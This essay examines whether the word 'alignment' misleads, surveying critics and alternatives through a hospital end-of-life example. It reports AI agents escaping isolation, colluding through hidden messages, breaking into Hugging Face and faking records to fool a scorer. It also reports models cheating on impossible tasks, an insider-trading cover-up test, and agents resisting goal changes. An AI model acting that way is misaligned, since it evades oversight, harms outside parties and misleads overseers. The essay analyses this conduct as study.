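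The risk from a model also depends on how much it is used, which a label like "99.99% aligned" doesn't show. Suppose the label means that the model does something disastrous in one run out of 10,000. Someone who tries it a hundred times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if a company runs 10,000 copies, and the copies behave independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

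The third confusion is between tools and agents. A translation app only has to translate when asked. Someone who lets an AI system manage their savings for ten years needs it to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and may not be able to take back control. Krueger calls doing what the user asks "intent alignment" and acting well in such unforeseen situations "value alignment", and says many researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" mean only intent alignment.

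Krueger isn't entirely consistent about this. Earlier in the essay he insists on the difference between an AI *behaving* as intended and an AI *trying* to do what people want. But he then describes intent alignment as the AI behaving as intended, whereas Christiano required only that it try. Krueger also writes that today's agents mostly carry out an instruction and wait for the next one. That is no longer a safe assumption, since some of the agents OpenAI tested in July 2026 could work for many days on a single task.

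His fourth worry is that people assume current methods will work on much more capable systems. Those systems may be better at deceiving their testers. AI companies also plan to have AI build its own successors, so a superintelligent system might work quite differently inside from anything researchers have tested their methods on.

Finally, Krueger objects to treating "solve alignment" as a synonym for "make sure AI turns out well". A perfectly obedient system could help a small group stage a coup. AI systems could also end up serving companies that care about profit, not people. This confusion wouldn't have arisen under Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 definition, which required good goals as well as reliable ones. The confusion became possible when researchers adopted narrower definitions but kept hoping that solving alignment would make AI turn out well.

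These are all real mistakes, but the claim that such mistakes make systems sound safer partly reflects which ones Krueger chose. The word "misaligned" can also alarm people unnecessarily. If alignment means task reliability, a program that crashes is misaligned, and a reader who sees it called that may think it is scheming when it only has a bug. A poorly aligned system can also be fairly safe if people contain it well. Still, there is reason to expect more errors that reassure people, because the companies that report on their models' alignment also sell those models.

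### Product development in disguise

Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that alignment work at AI companies often turns into "product development in disguise". She compared RLHF to the focus groups that companies use to design and market products. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their models to give helpful, harmless and honest answers. Dai thought these aims were reasonable for a chatbot, but argued that choosing values for a useful product is much easier than choosing values that would prevent a catastrophe.

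Dai also thought that the methods mostly changed a model's surface behavior. A company can train a chatbot never to use a racial slur without removing its stereotypes. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, one produced "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", both of them shy, studious and frustrated by their parents' expectations. One of the principles that Anthropic used to train Claude was to choose the response that *implied* that the system wanted only the good of humanity, which a model could do well on by learning to sound good.

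Dai didn't want the companies to stop, and she conceded that the research problems were difficult and that the methods might help with concrete harms. But she doubted it was a coincidence that the main directions in alignment research were so well suited to building better products.

The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. People want both chatbots and superintelligent machines to do as they are told, so alignment work would have some overlap with product work even if the companies cared only about preventing extinction. A better test is whether the companies do alignment work that no customer would notice.

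They now do some of it, or at least promise to. The alignment plan in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) includes training models against unauthorised access, rewarding them for honesty about what they have done, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene during training. It also includes tests of models that OpenAI will never release, which are hard to describe as product development. In a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some training and accepted significant delays to its research.

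But most of the plan would also please business customers, who don't want to pay for an agent that lies about having finished the job. OpenAI also wrote it after an embarrassing public failure, and the report contains more promises than results. Dai's description fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the plans of 2026, but her suspicion about incentives still applies. Some people in the field are more pessimistic than she was. The forum post *What just happened?* argues that "alignment research" is no longer robustly good for the world under any widespread definition.

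### Is alignment nearly solved?

Researchers have recently been debating whether alignment is close to solved. Their debate is a good test of Krueger's complaint because it should show whether the word misleads the people who use it most.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in *Alignment will happen by default* (late 2025) that "intent-alignment is basically happening". He quit his job in AI safety that December because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control.

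The classic theory predicted that heavier training on an imperfect target would produce machines with goals nobody wanted. Garriga-Alonso observes that companies have trained their models harder, but the models have become better at following their developers' intentions. In a well-known test, a model playing a stock trader makes an illegal trade on inside information and covers it up. He thinks the model behaved like an employee who senses what the boss would like but won't ask for. The rate of this behavior fell almost to zero when the testers plainly told the model not to do such things, and rose almost to 100% when they encouraged it.

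One objection is that the models are still too weak to attempt a takeover. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide a takeover plan in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen one there.

Part of the argument that followed was about what counts as lying. One commenter replied that models lied to them every day. For example, they had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and got invented ones. Others said this was a mistake and not a lie, because the model had failed to read the file and made up quotations instead. The first commenter answered that the invented quotations looked exactly like what a user would want to see, and that the model never mentioned its trouble with the file. Researchers could investigate whether the model had some internal sign that it couldn't read the PDF, but whether to call the result dishonest would still depend on what people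 mean by the word.

Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, raises a similar problem. Garriga-Alonso calls it very strongly aligned, partly because it resists attempts to make it harmful. Soares and colleagues wanted machines that don't resist their makers. The same resistance counts as alignment if the target is good values and as misalignment if the target is accepting correction, so no experiment could settle whether the model is aligned.

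Leike is also optimistic, but more cautious. Early in 2025 he was worried enough about deception and cheating in new models to write an internal memo, which he says has not aged well. Between May and November of that year, Anthropic's models improved greatly in its automated audits, and he judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be about as aligned as Anthropic's best. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. He says no one has solved the problem of aligning systems that people can't follow. His team spent much of 2025 on how to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. His optimism depends on a smaller goal, which is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest.

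The doubters worry about the next stage of AI, and don't necessarily think worse of present models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a member of Anthropic's staff adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (2026) quotes the response of Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing. Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly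 at full speed for much longer.

Leike and Hubinger agree that nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than people, though a headline might put them on opposite sides. The sharper disagreement about facts is between the two optimists, Leike and Garriga-Alonso. Garriga-Alonso expects that present tools will probably be enough, with each aligned model helping to supervise the next. Leike expects many of those tools to stop working in the same way once people can't follow what a model is doing. Replacing the term "alignment" would not resolve this disagreement.

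None of these people seems to be confused in the ways Krueger describes. Garriga-Alonso argues, rather than assumes, that present methods will carry over to stronger systems. He doesn't equate alignment with a good future either, since his list of remaining problems includes bioterrorism, permanent dictatorship and economic pressures that destroy everything people value. He may well be wrong, but not because he misunderstands the term. It is more likely to mislead people who hear "alignment is basically happening" without the rest of the argument.

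### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public products.

The test measured hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. To see what the models could do, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses on its products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet.

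*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already discovered how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got the text, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them fool the scorer. The scorer didn't check how they had got the text, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

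This was an alignment failure in the sense of task reliability, because OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw. But that conclusion depends on judging the agents by OpenAI's intentions. Many of the agents already had the right text, and the scorer would have accepted it, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have recorded a success.

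Social judiciousness fits the case badly. The agents damaged an outside company, but this was a single break-in rather than a social trend, and OpenAI hadn't deployed the research model to the public. This sense does draw attention to the people involved. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand what those messages meant. A critic of how AI companies behave might care more about that than about anything the agents did.

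Takeover avoidance is the hardest to judge. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents wanted power over people. The agents faked some records of their own actions, but in every case the investigators saw, the reason they gave was to deceive the scorer rather than a human. However, they also seized control of other people's computers because it looked useful for passing a test, and a takeover could start from the same kind of motive. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full takeover. One reader wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for systems that were trying very hard to finish a task. By the reasoning in *Corrigibility*, Cotra and this reader could both be right.

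The answer is clearest under Christiano's definition. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. The agents had the relevant information about their operators' wishes and acted against those wishes.

The three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't catch the model lying but can't rule out that it did.

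### A fault in the word or in the claims?

OpenAI described the break-in fairly frankly. It wrote that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which specifies both what was misaligned and with what. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that the company had concluded the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The falsely reassuring phrase in the technical report is "outlier scenario", not "misaligned". In the same report, OpenAI shows that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating.

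Many careful documents already do what Krueger asks. AI companies release each major model with a system card, a report on how it performed in tests. A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post quotes a finding from the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. When testers gave the model impossible programming tasks, it cheated 35% of the time, even though they had told it to say so if a task was infeasible. The finding includes a rate, a situation and the exact instruction, so readers are unlikely to take it as a claim that the model is simply aligned.

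Leike describes the same model as "even more aligned" than its predecessor. His statement is based on the automated audits and may be true, but a reader who saw only that sentence would be unlikely to guess the 35% figure, because the comparison leaves out how often the model still fails and in what circumstances. Impossible tasks mattered a great deal eight months later, when a different company's agents encountered some.

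This supports the reply that the problem is the claims, not the word. "Safe", "honest" and "reliable" would have the same problem. A company can call a model "safe" without giving evidence or saying how safe it is, and "safe" is, if anything, more comforting than "aligned". Of Krueger's five confusions, only the last depends much on the word "alignment" itself, because some people once used it to include good outcomes and many readers still understand it that way.

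But the word "aligned" makes it especially easy to leave out the setting in which a model runs, because it sounds like a description of the model alone. After the break-in, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems it should leave alone. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Even a careful answer to "how aligned is this model?" could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred if it doesn't mention the setting. To report such a result honestly, a company has to say which instructions the model had, what other systems were monitoring it, and how often it still misbehaved.

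## Does the word assume the wrong goal?

Some critics would object to the word "aligned" even if all companies defined it precisely and reported exactly how they had tested for it. They think the word leads researchers to pursue the wrong goal, such as teaching a machine a single set of human values or making it carry out its owner's wishes. Most of them propose a different goal, and some also want a different word.

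Suppose a hospital offers an AI assistant to patients' families. A man has had a severe stroke and is unconscious on a ventilator, and his doctors think he is unlikely to wake up. His daughter believes that life is sacred and wants the treatment to continue. His son is sure that their father would have hated to live like this and wants the treatment to stop. Both understand the prognosis, and both ask the assistant for help.

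### Three assumptions

In the essay that lists six "alignment problems", Grietzer also criticises what the essay calls the Berkeley Model of Alignment, a theory named after work at a Berkeley research centre in the late 2010s. According to this theory, advanced AI agents either have learned to score outcomes as people would or aim to take over. Teaching machines what people value would therefore be nearly all the work needed, because it would both prevent a takeover and secure a good future. Grietzer concedes that fewer technical researchers now think this way, but believes that the theory still shapes discussions of strategy, and objects to three of its assumptions.

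One assumption is that engineers can work out how to give a machine a goal and leave the choice of goal to somebody else. Grietzer doubts this because a goal that suits one training method may be very hard to specify with another. For example, a hospital could easily train an assistant to maximise the number of days patients survive, because it can count them. "Help a patient's family reach a decision they can live with" is much harder to turn into a score, and the family may not know for years whether the assistant succeeded. Engineers who choose a method that needs quick scores have therefore favoured some values over others, perhaps without noticing.

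The best reply comes from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Leike and colleagues claim that training on human feedback is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people can supply enough feedback. This is plausible for anything a rater can judge by reading an answer. For example, the same method could train one hospital's assistant to follow Catholic teaching and another's to follow secular medical ethics. But Grietzer's doubt applies to the condition about feedback, since nobody can supply much feedback today on how a family will feel in five years. Grietzer admits that somebody might discover a fully general method, for instance by reading goals from people's brains.

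Another assumption is that the main difficulty is teaching machines what people value. Grietzer answers that people can be kind and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about. A good nurse who has just met the family doesn't know whether they are religious, so she asks. Knowing people's values isn't enough, because a system can understand what people care about without caring about it. An AI product's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its interface and its users' habits, so it isn't a single agent with a single set of values. A model that understood both siblings perfectly would still serve them badly if the screen showed a large button for "discuss ending treatment" and no button for continuing it.

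Many alignment researchers would agree with all of this. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there was "no need to solve human values" before making a superhuman AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano's definition requires only that a system try to do what people want, not that it know their values. So this objection weakens the case for one theory of alignment, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the word holds that theory.

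Finally, Grietzer criticises the assumption that researchers can set social and economic conditions aside. Peter Eckersley, the late founder of the AI Objectives Institute, worried that markets favour powerful AI systems that maximise profit at the public's expense. A hospital that bills for each day a patient spends on a ventilator and an insurer that pays those bills would want different things from the same assistant, and a perfectly obedient model could serve either.

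A researcher can reply that this is a division of labour. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak limits his subject to technical means of preventing large-scale harm, and says outright that these alone can't deal with mass surveillance or authoritarian governments. The reply is fair from anyone equally explicit about those limits, but not from someone who promises that solving alignment will make AI turn out well.

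Grietzer doesn't want researchers to study only institutions. An AI system can inherit a hospital's profit motive only if the hospital can control it, so the social view assumes some technical success. A better understanding of families could also make an assistant better at manipulating them.

### Aligned with whom?

The hospital has to decide whether the assistant should serve the wishes of the father, whichever relative is typing, the doctors or the hospital itself.

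Researchers seldom specify the values they want AI to align with. For their August 2026 paper, Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on "value alignment" from 2016 to 2024. They found that 91% named no particular group of people whose values the AI should follow, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, and some of those took the preferences from another AI model.

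Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, all of which involve training models on preferences, so their sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences. Two people read each paper. They agreed only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, but at least 80% of the time on whether it said whose values it meant.

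The omission has consequences outside research. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company said its training method made them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently checked. An official who hears "aligned with human values" cannot tell whether this means the values of Europeans, of Anthropic's staff or of the people who rated the models' answers.

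After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, an article in the online magazine Social Europe asked, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" It said that the people who run AI companies have very different interests from American workers or people in poorer countries. It concluded that making AI serve society and preventing a rogue superintelligence are separate problems that need separate responses.

This is a good reason to ask anyone who says "aligned" to specify with what or whom. But it gives little reason to prefer another word, because somebody would also have to decide whose norms count as "appropriate" and who gets to negotiate them.

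### Preferences as evidence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the idea that an aligned system is one that satisfies people's preferences, a view it calls "preferentism". The usual form of this view assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences, that being rational means satisfying those preferences as much as possible, and that an AI system serving many people should maximise some total of their preferences.

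The argument for a total rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough to write as a utility function, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI's own preferences are just as consistent. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the AI does too. Then the AI's utility function has to be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

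*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

This does little to settle the disagreement between the son and daughter. Suppose each assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome they want and 0 to the other. Continuing the treatment then gets a score equal to the daughter's weight, and stopping it gets a score equal to the son's. If the weights are equal, as Harsanyi thought they should be, the two options tie. But a utility function has no natural scale. If the assistant multiplies all the daughter's utilities by ten, they still describe the same choices, but continuing the treatment now scores higher. Somebody has to decide how her loss compares with his, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that utility theory can't justify that comparison.

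Preferences can fail as a guide even for one person. Many systems that learn from human choices assume that people choose better options more often, but with some noise:

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* · E[*U*(*c*)])

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of choosing option *c*, E[*U*(*c*)] is its expected utility, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the patient's wife is torn and, on different days, chooses each option equally often. The formula implies that she values the two equally. If she did, a trivial advantage, such as a quieter room if the treatment continues, ought to make her lean towards continuing it, but it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that she may find the options incomparable, because no common scale measures her husband's life against his dignity.

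Preferences also change. A healthy man may say he would never accept a ventilator, then accept one when he is ill. Perhaps he has learned something about what illness is like, or has just got used to having fewer choices. An assistant told to follow his preferences would still need to know whether to follow the earlier or the later ones.

A system that maximises preferences over a long period might even change the subject. If it adds up its rewards across every kind of conversation, it can raise its total by steering people towards the kinds where it scores well. The hospital's assistant might gently move the wife from her husband's future to her insurance forms, which are easier to get right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that do their best within each conversation but have no preference between kinds of conversation. They admit it is unclear how to do this at scale.

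Their main proposal is to align each system with standards that fit its role, and to let the people it affects negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone values, leaves hard choices to that person, puts the person's values above a passing request and avoids harming others.

A developer who followed this advice would start with the standard rather than the ratings. The hospital might write it with patients, relatives, doctors and disability groups. Raters would then judge whether an answer met the standard, not which answer they liked, and the hospital might give extra weight to raters who had faced such a decision themselves. The assistant would explain both options to the siblings and help each of them describe what their father had cared about, without ranking the outcomes for them.

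That is a smaller change than the philosophy makes it sound. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers who use human feedback already tend to ask raters whether answers are helpful or harmless, rather than what the raters privately want. The ratings are then evidence about a standard, and developers are wrong to describe them as the goal.

One objection is that people won't agree on the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can ask what people *would* agree to, and that where a disagreement harms nobody else, each side can use its own system. But asking what people would agree to gives a lot of power to whoever decides what that is. Separate systems don't help the siblings much, because they would still have to make one decision about their father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a better reply, that people agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of outcomes.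 The siblings may never agree about the ventilator, but they could probably agree that the assistant shouldn't lie to either of them.

None of this leads Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to give up the word "alignment". They want to change what AI is aligned with.

### The quilt

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) trace much of alignment research to a seldom-stated assumption. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They call the assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on values.

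Their main example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a machine would pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". On this view, the siblings' quarrel is a sort of mistake, and a wise enough machine could work out what both siblings would come to think.

Leibo and colleagues think this may never happen and doesn't need to. They compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They borrow their picture of society from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing a huge patchwork quilt. The patches keep their different patterns but are held together by laws, manners and habits of compromise. For example, someone who loses in court may accept the verdict without thinking it right.

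They therefore ask how people can live together, rather than how to align AI with human values. In their view, a system fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting, an idea several of them had developed at length in 2024. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant is out of place in technical support, even if the same model runs both.

Leibo and colleagues give developers four principles. Systems should have more information about their setting, communities should be able to adapt them, the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over them. One company could supply a general model with basic safety limits, which a Catholic hospital and a secular hospice would then adapt in different ways. The assistant would have information on who decides for an unconscious patient under local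 law and how a relative can challenge the decision. It would also need sensitive information about the family, and Leibo and colleagues accept that this calls for strong privacy protection, such as processing the data on the user's own device.

The approach suits the siblings in one respect, because it doesn't assume that either of them is confused. But they don't live in separate communities, each with its own norms. The son may be an atheist whose father is in a Catholic hospital only because the ambulance took him there, so letting the hospital's community set the norms would mean siding with his sister.

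Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact, since communities differ over what counts as good evidence. This is dangerous in a hospital, because whether the father's brain still responds to sound doesn't depend on local custom. They do accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, and a developer would be wise to keep that concession.

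The most serious difficulty concerns powerful AI. Leibo and colleagues expect some misalignment to remain whatever researchers do, so they want institutions that stop any person, group or machine from gaining overwhelming power. They consider that a capable AI system might manipulate the feedback it is meant to learn from, and they propose decentralised feedback that gets stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build it. Their approach therefore depends heavily on the basic safety limits, which would be the same on every patch and which somebody would have to get the model to obey.

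### People adapting to machines

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) keep the word "alignment" but broaden its meaning. They reviewed more than 400 papers, mostly from 2019 to January 2024, and concluded that researchers tend to treat alignment as a fixed, one-way process in which a machine comes to match people. In their version, people also learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI.

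A developer would therefore have to test the users as well as the model. The developer would need to find out whether the daughter knows that the assistant has never examined her father, whether the son would notice if it got the law wrong, and whether the doctors still form their own opinion before reading its summary after six months of use. An ordinary test of the model's answers would miss all of this.

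But "aligning humans to AI" can go wrong if families gradually come to want whatever the assistant tends to suggest. They will be happier with it, and it will look better aligned. Shen and colleagues partly guard against this by including criticism in their definition. For that safeguard to work, the hospital would have to measure whether people can still find fault with the assistant, separately from whether they like it.

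### Should the machine obey?

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, worries about AI that does exactly as it is told. By "alignment" he means intent alignment, and he is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people in every area. He argues that such a system would make its operators enormously powerful and that one of them would eventually abuse that power.

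He uses a distinction of Bostrom's to explain why this danger is different. The risk that AGI has the wrong goals comes mostly from the transition to AGI and should fall sharply once researchers know how to prevent that, but the risk from obedient AGI lasts for as long as such systems exist.

Suppose a government short of money tells every hospital's AI assistant to nudge the families of expensive patients towards stopping treatment. An intent-aligned assistant will try to do so. A law against such orders might not help, because a leader who ignored it would still have AI systems that obeyed him. Friederich compares such systems to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the rules meant to constrain him.

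He would prefer AI that is "unaligned" in the right way. It would respect human and civil rights, help to meet people's needs and resist capture by any individual. He compares it to a university with academic freedom, or to a constitutional court. To make the assistant refuse the government's order, a developer would have to train it to hold commitments that not even its owner could switch off.

But a machine built to resist a tyrant may also resist the engineer who finds a mistake in its idea of human rights. Soares and colleagues were trying to avoid this problem in *Corrigibility*. Friederich expects that such systems might acquire preferences of their own, perhaps about how people organise their economy, and that people would accept some of these to keep the arrangement working. He also speculates that AI would have less reason to hide its goals if developers didn't insist on full alignment.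 That may be true of harmless goals, but developers would still shut down a system whose goals looked catastrophic, so that system would still have a reason to hide them.

Barak takes nearly the opposite view. He sees alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love for humanity. People write a detailed specification, and the AI follows it exactly where it is clear. Where it is unclear, the AI follows its spirit, in a way that a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. It turns to higher moral principles only to fill gaps. "Robust" means that the AI keeps complying even when someone hostile supplies part of its input, such as a forged doctor's letter pasted into the chat.

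The hospital would then spend much of its effort on the rules. They might require the assistant to report the doctors' prognosis accurately, explain the law and never recommend ending treatment. If the son asked the assistant to tell his sister that the doctors had already decided, the rules might not cover the case, but almost any juror would object.

Barak prefers ordinary people to experts in ethics, and says that in his time at Harvard he saw no sign that ethicists were better at moral questions than computer scientists. But ordinary people are deeply divided over end-of-life care. A jury could help with the son's request to deceive his sister, but much less with the question of the ventilator, so someone would have to write a specification that covers it.

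Barak acknowledges that his approach rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it as an attack. An AI built on Barak's approach wouldn't override its chain of command for moral reasons, and he thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. He also says that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance, and he leaves open who writes the specification. Someone could specify that an AI should do as much harm as possible. He responds that well-behaved systems need to outmatch the harmful ones, much as police forces need to outmatch criminals.

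The disagreement is about whether people should worry more about an obedient machine with a bad owner or a disobedient machine with bad values. For present systems Barak has the better case, because developers can't yet verify a model's values, and people need to be able to correct mistakes. But his approach doesn't answer Friederich's worry about owners. A specification could forbid the government's order to the hospitals, but only if the government couldn't rewrite the specification.

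### Choosing a goal and making a system pursue it

All of these proposals need a way to get a machine to do what its designers have chosen. Some researchers call this "aimability", and call choosing a good goal "goalcraft". An assistant isn't safe if it behaves appropriately only when someone is checking, or if it has only learned to sound as though it respects human rights.

Replacing OpenAI's goal with appropriateness, symbiosis or a negotiated standard would not by itself have helped prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack violated all three, and many of the agents knew they were breaking a rule and carried on.

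The critics can reply that some goals are harder than others to get a machine to pursue, which is the strongest part of Grietzer's argument. A developer can check whether the assistant has told the two siblings the same facts, but nobody could check whether it was maximising humanity's combined preferences. Leibo and colleagues can add that a society with many centres of power is more likely to survive a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Barak, who disagrees with them about much else, thinks so too.

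Those are good reasons to choose goals more carefully and to build institutions that can cope when a system fails, but the field still needs a word for making a system pursue the goal. Friederich's rejection of "alignment" depends on defining it as obedience to an operator, and Leibo and colleagues rejected a version that requires universal agreement about values. The general sense of the word requires neither obedience nor agreement, which is why Zhi-Xuan and Shen could change the target and keep the name.

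## Would narrower terms work better, or should the word be kept?

Several people have proposed narrower terms than "alignment" to avoid conflicting judgments about the same system. Suppose a dictator has an AI system that does whatever he tells it, and he uses it to read everyone's messages, direct the police and make his rule permanent, but nobody dies. The system is aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to do what its operator wants, but not by Soares and Fallenstein's, because it doesn't pursue beneficial goals.

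### Aimability and goalcraft

The forum post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* divides the subject in two. "Aimability" means building AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether that intention is good or bad. "Goalcraft" means finding the goals for AI that would lead to the best outcomes. The dictator's system is highly aimable but has a bad goal.

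The post's author ran some Twitter polls and reports that respondents were fairly evenly split over whether "alignment" means aiming an AI or choosing its goal. The author compares the word to a made-up field called "Gud Car Studies", which would put the engineers who design engines in the same department as the programmers who write navigation software. An engineer can build a good engine without knowing where the driver wants to go. The author thinks researchers can likewise study either aiming or goals without knowing much about the other.

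The author also thinks that few people work on choosing an AI's goals because the task has no popular name, and fears that extremists will end up doing it instead. Nearly all technical work on alignment is about aimability, where a researcher can quickly improve a number and publish a paper. The missing name is a doubtful explanation, because MIRI's circle once called the choice of goals "friendliness content" and that didn't draw many people to the topic. A better explanation, from the author's own history, is that Yudkowsky discouraged the topic on an early mailing list because he expected people to waste their time arguing about politics.

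The comparison with cars fails when somebody wants to change the destination. A driver can enter a new address at any time, but an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from replacing that goal, as Soares and colleagues showed in *Corrigibility*. The choice of goal therefore affects whether anyone can aim the system again. A researcher trying to build a machine that accepts correction is working on both aimability and goalcraft, and the proposed vocabulary has no good term for that work.

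"Aimability" also doesn't resolve two problems with "alignment". Its definition lists the creator, the developer, the owner and the user as if they all wanted the same thing. If a shop tells its AI assistant to sell extended warranties, and a customer asks it whether the warranty is worth the money, the assistant can't serve both. The definition also requires the system to *do* what somebody intends, so Christiano's well-meaning assistant that buys the wrong fruit would fail. "Intent alignment" at least separates motive from skill. "Goalcraft" is the more useful of the two new words, because researchers have no other short name for deciding what an AI should aim at.

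### AI existential safety

Another way to narrow the subject is to name the disaster instead of a property of the machine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing AI from causing human extinction. Critch and Krueger chose extinction over global catastrophes more broadly because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

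Critch and Krueger define alignment as getting an AI system to behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Existential safety depends only on whether people survive, and they describe several ways in which people might not, even if no developer built a machine that disobeyed. A terrorist group might release a dangerous system on purpose. Or one company might deploy a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability, and another group might publish an algorithm that happens to supply it. If the system learned the algorithm, it could become impossible to stop, although neither group had built an unstoppable machine.

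Their most worrying example is an economy that no longer needs people. Idealistic founders set up companies that AI runs entirely, at first in finance and manufacturing, and later in mining and oil. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need, and people have nothing left to trade. If the companies' waste or resource use makes the Earth unlivable, humanity could die out even though each company was doing what its founders had asked.

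Critch and Krueger analyse such cases in terms of people *delegating* tasks to machines, rather than machines having values. They say this keeps attention on the people responsible and avoids arguments about whether AI systems have a point of view. Good delegation requires three human abilities. Suppose a port uses an AI system to schedule its ships. The harbour master needs to understand what the system will do in a storm (comprehension), tell it that the ship carrying medicines goes first (instruction), and switch it off if it doesn't follow her instructions (control).

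They then count the people and the systems. The cases in this table are illustrations.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | A doctor asks a system to read a scan | A company sets a thousand agents to work on its software |
| **Several people or institutions** | Six countries share a system that manages a river | Rival banks trade with one another through their own programs |

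Most technical research on catastrophic risk in 2020 concerned the top left box, where one person delegates to one system, and most people also imagine that box when they hear "aligned". Critch and Krueger argue that this situation wouldn't last long. Once one person can delegate well to one powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its makers will want to sell copies of it. The break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the top right box, because it involved several agents that left one another messages and all worked for OpenAI.

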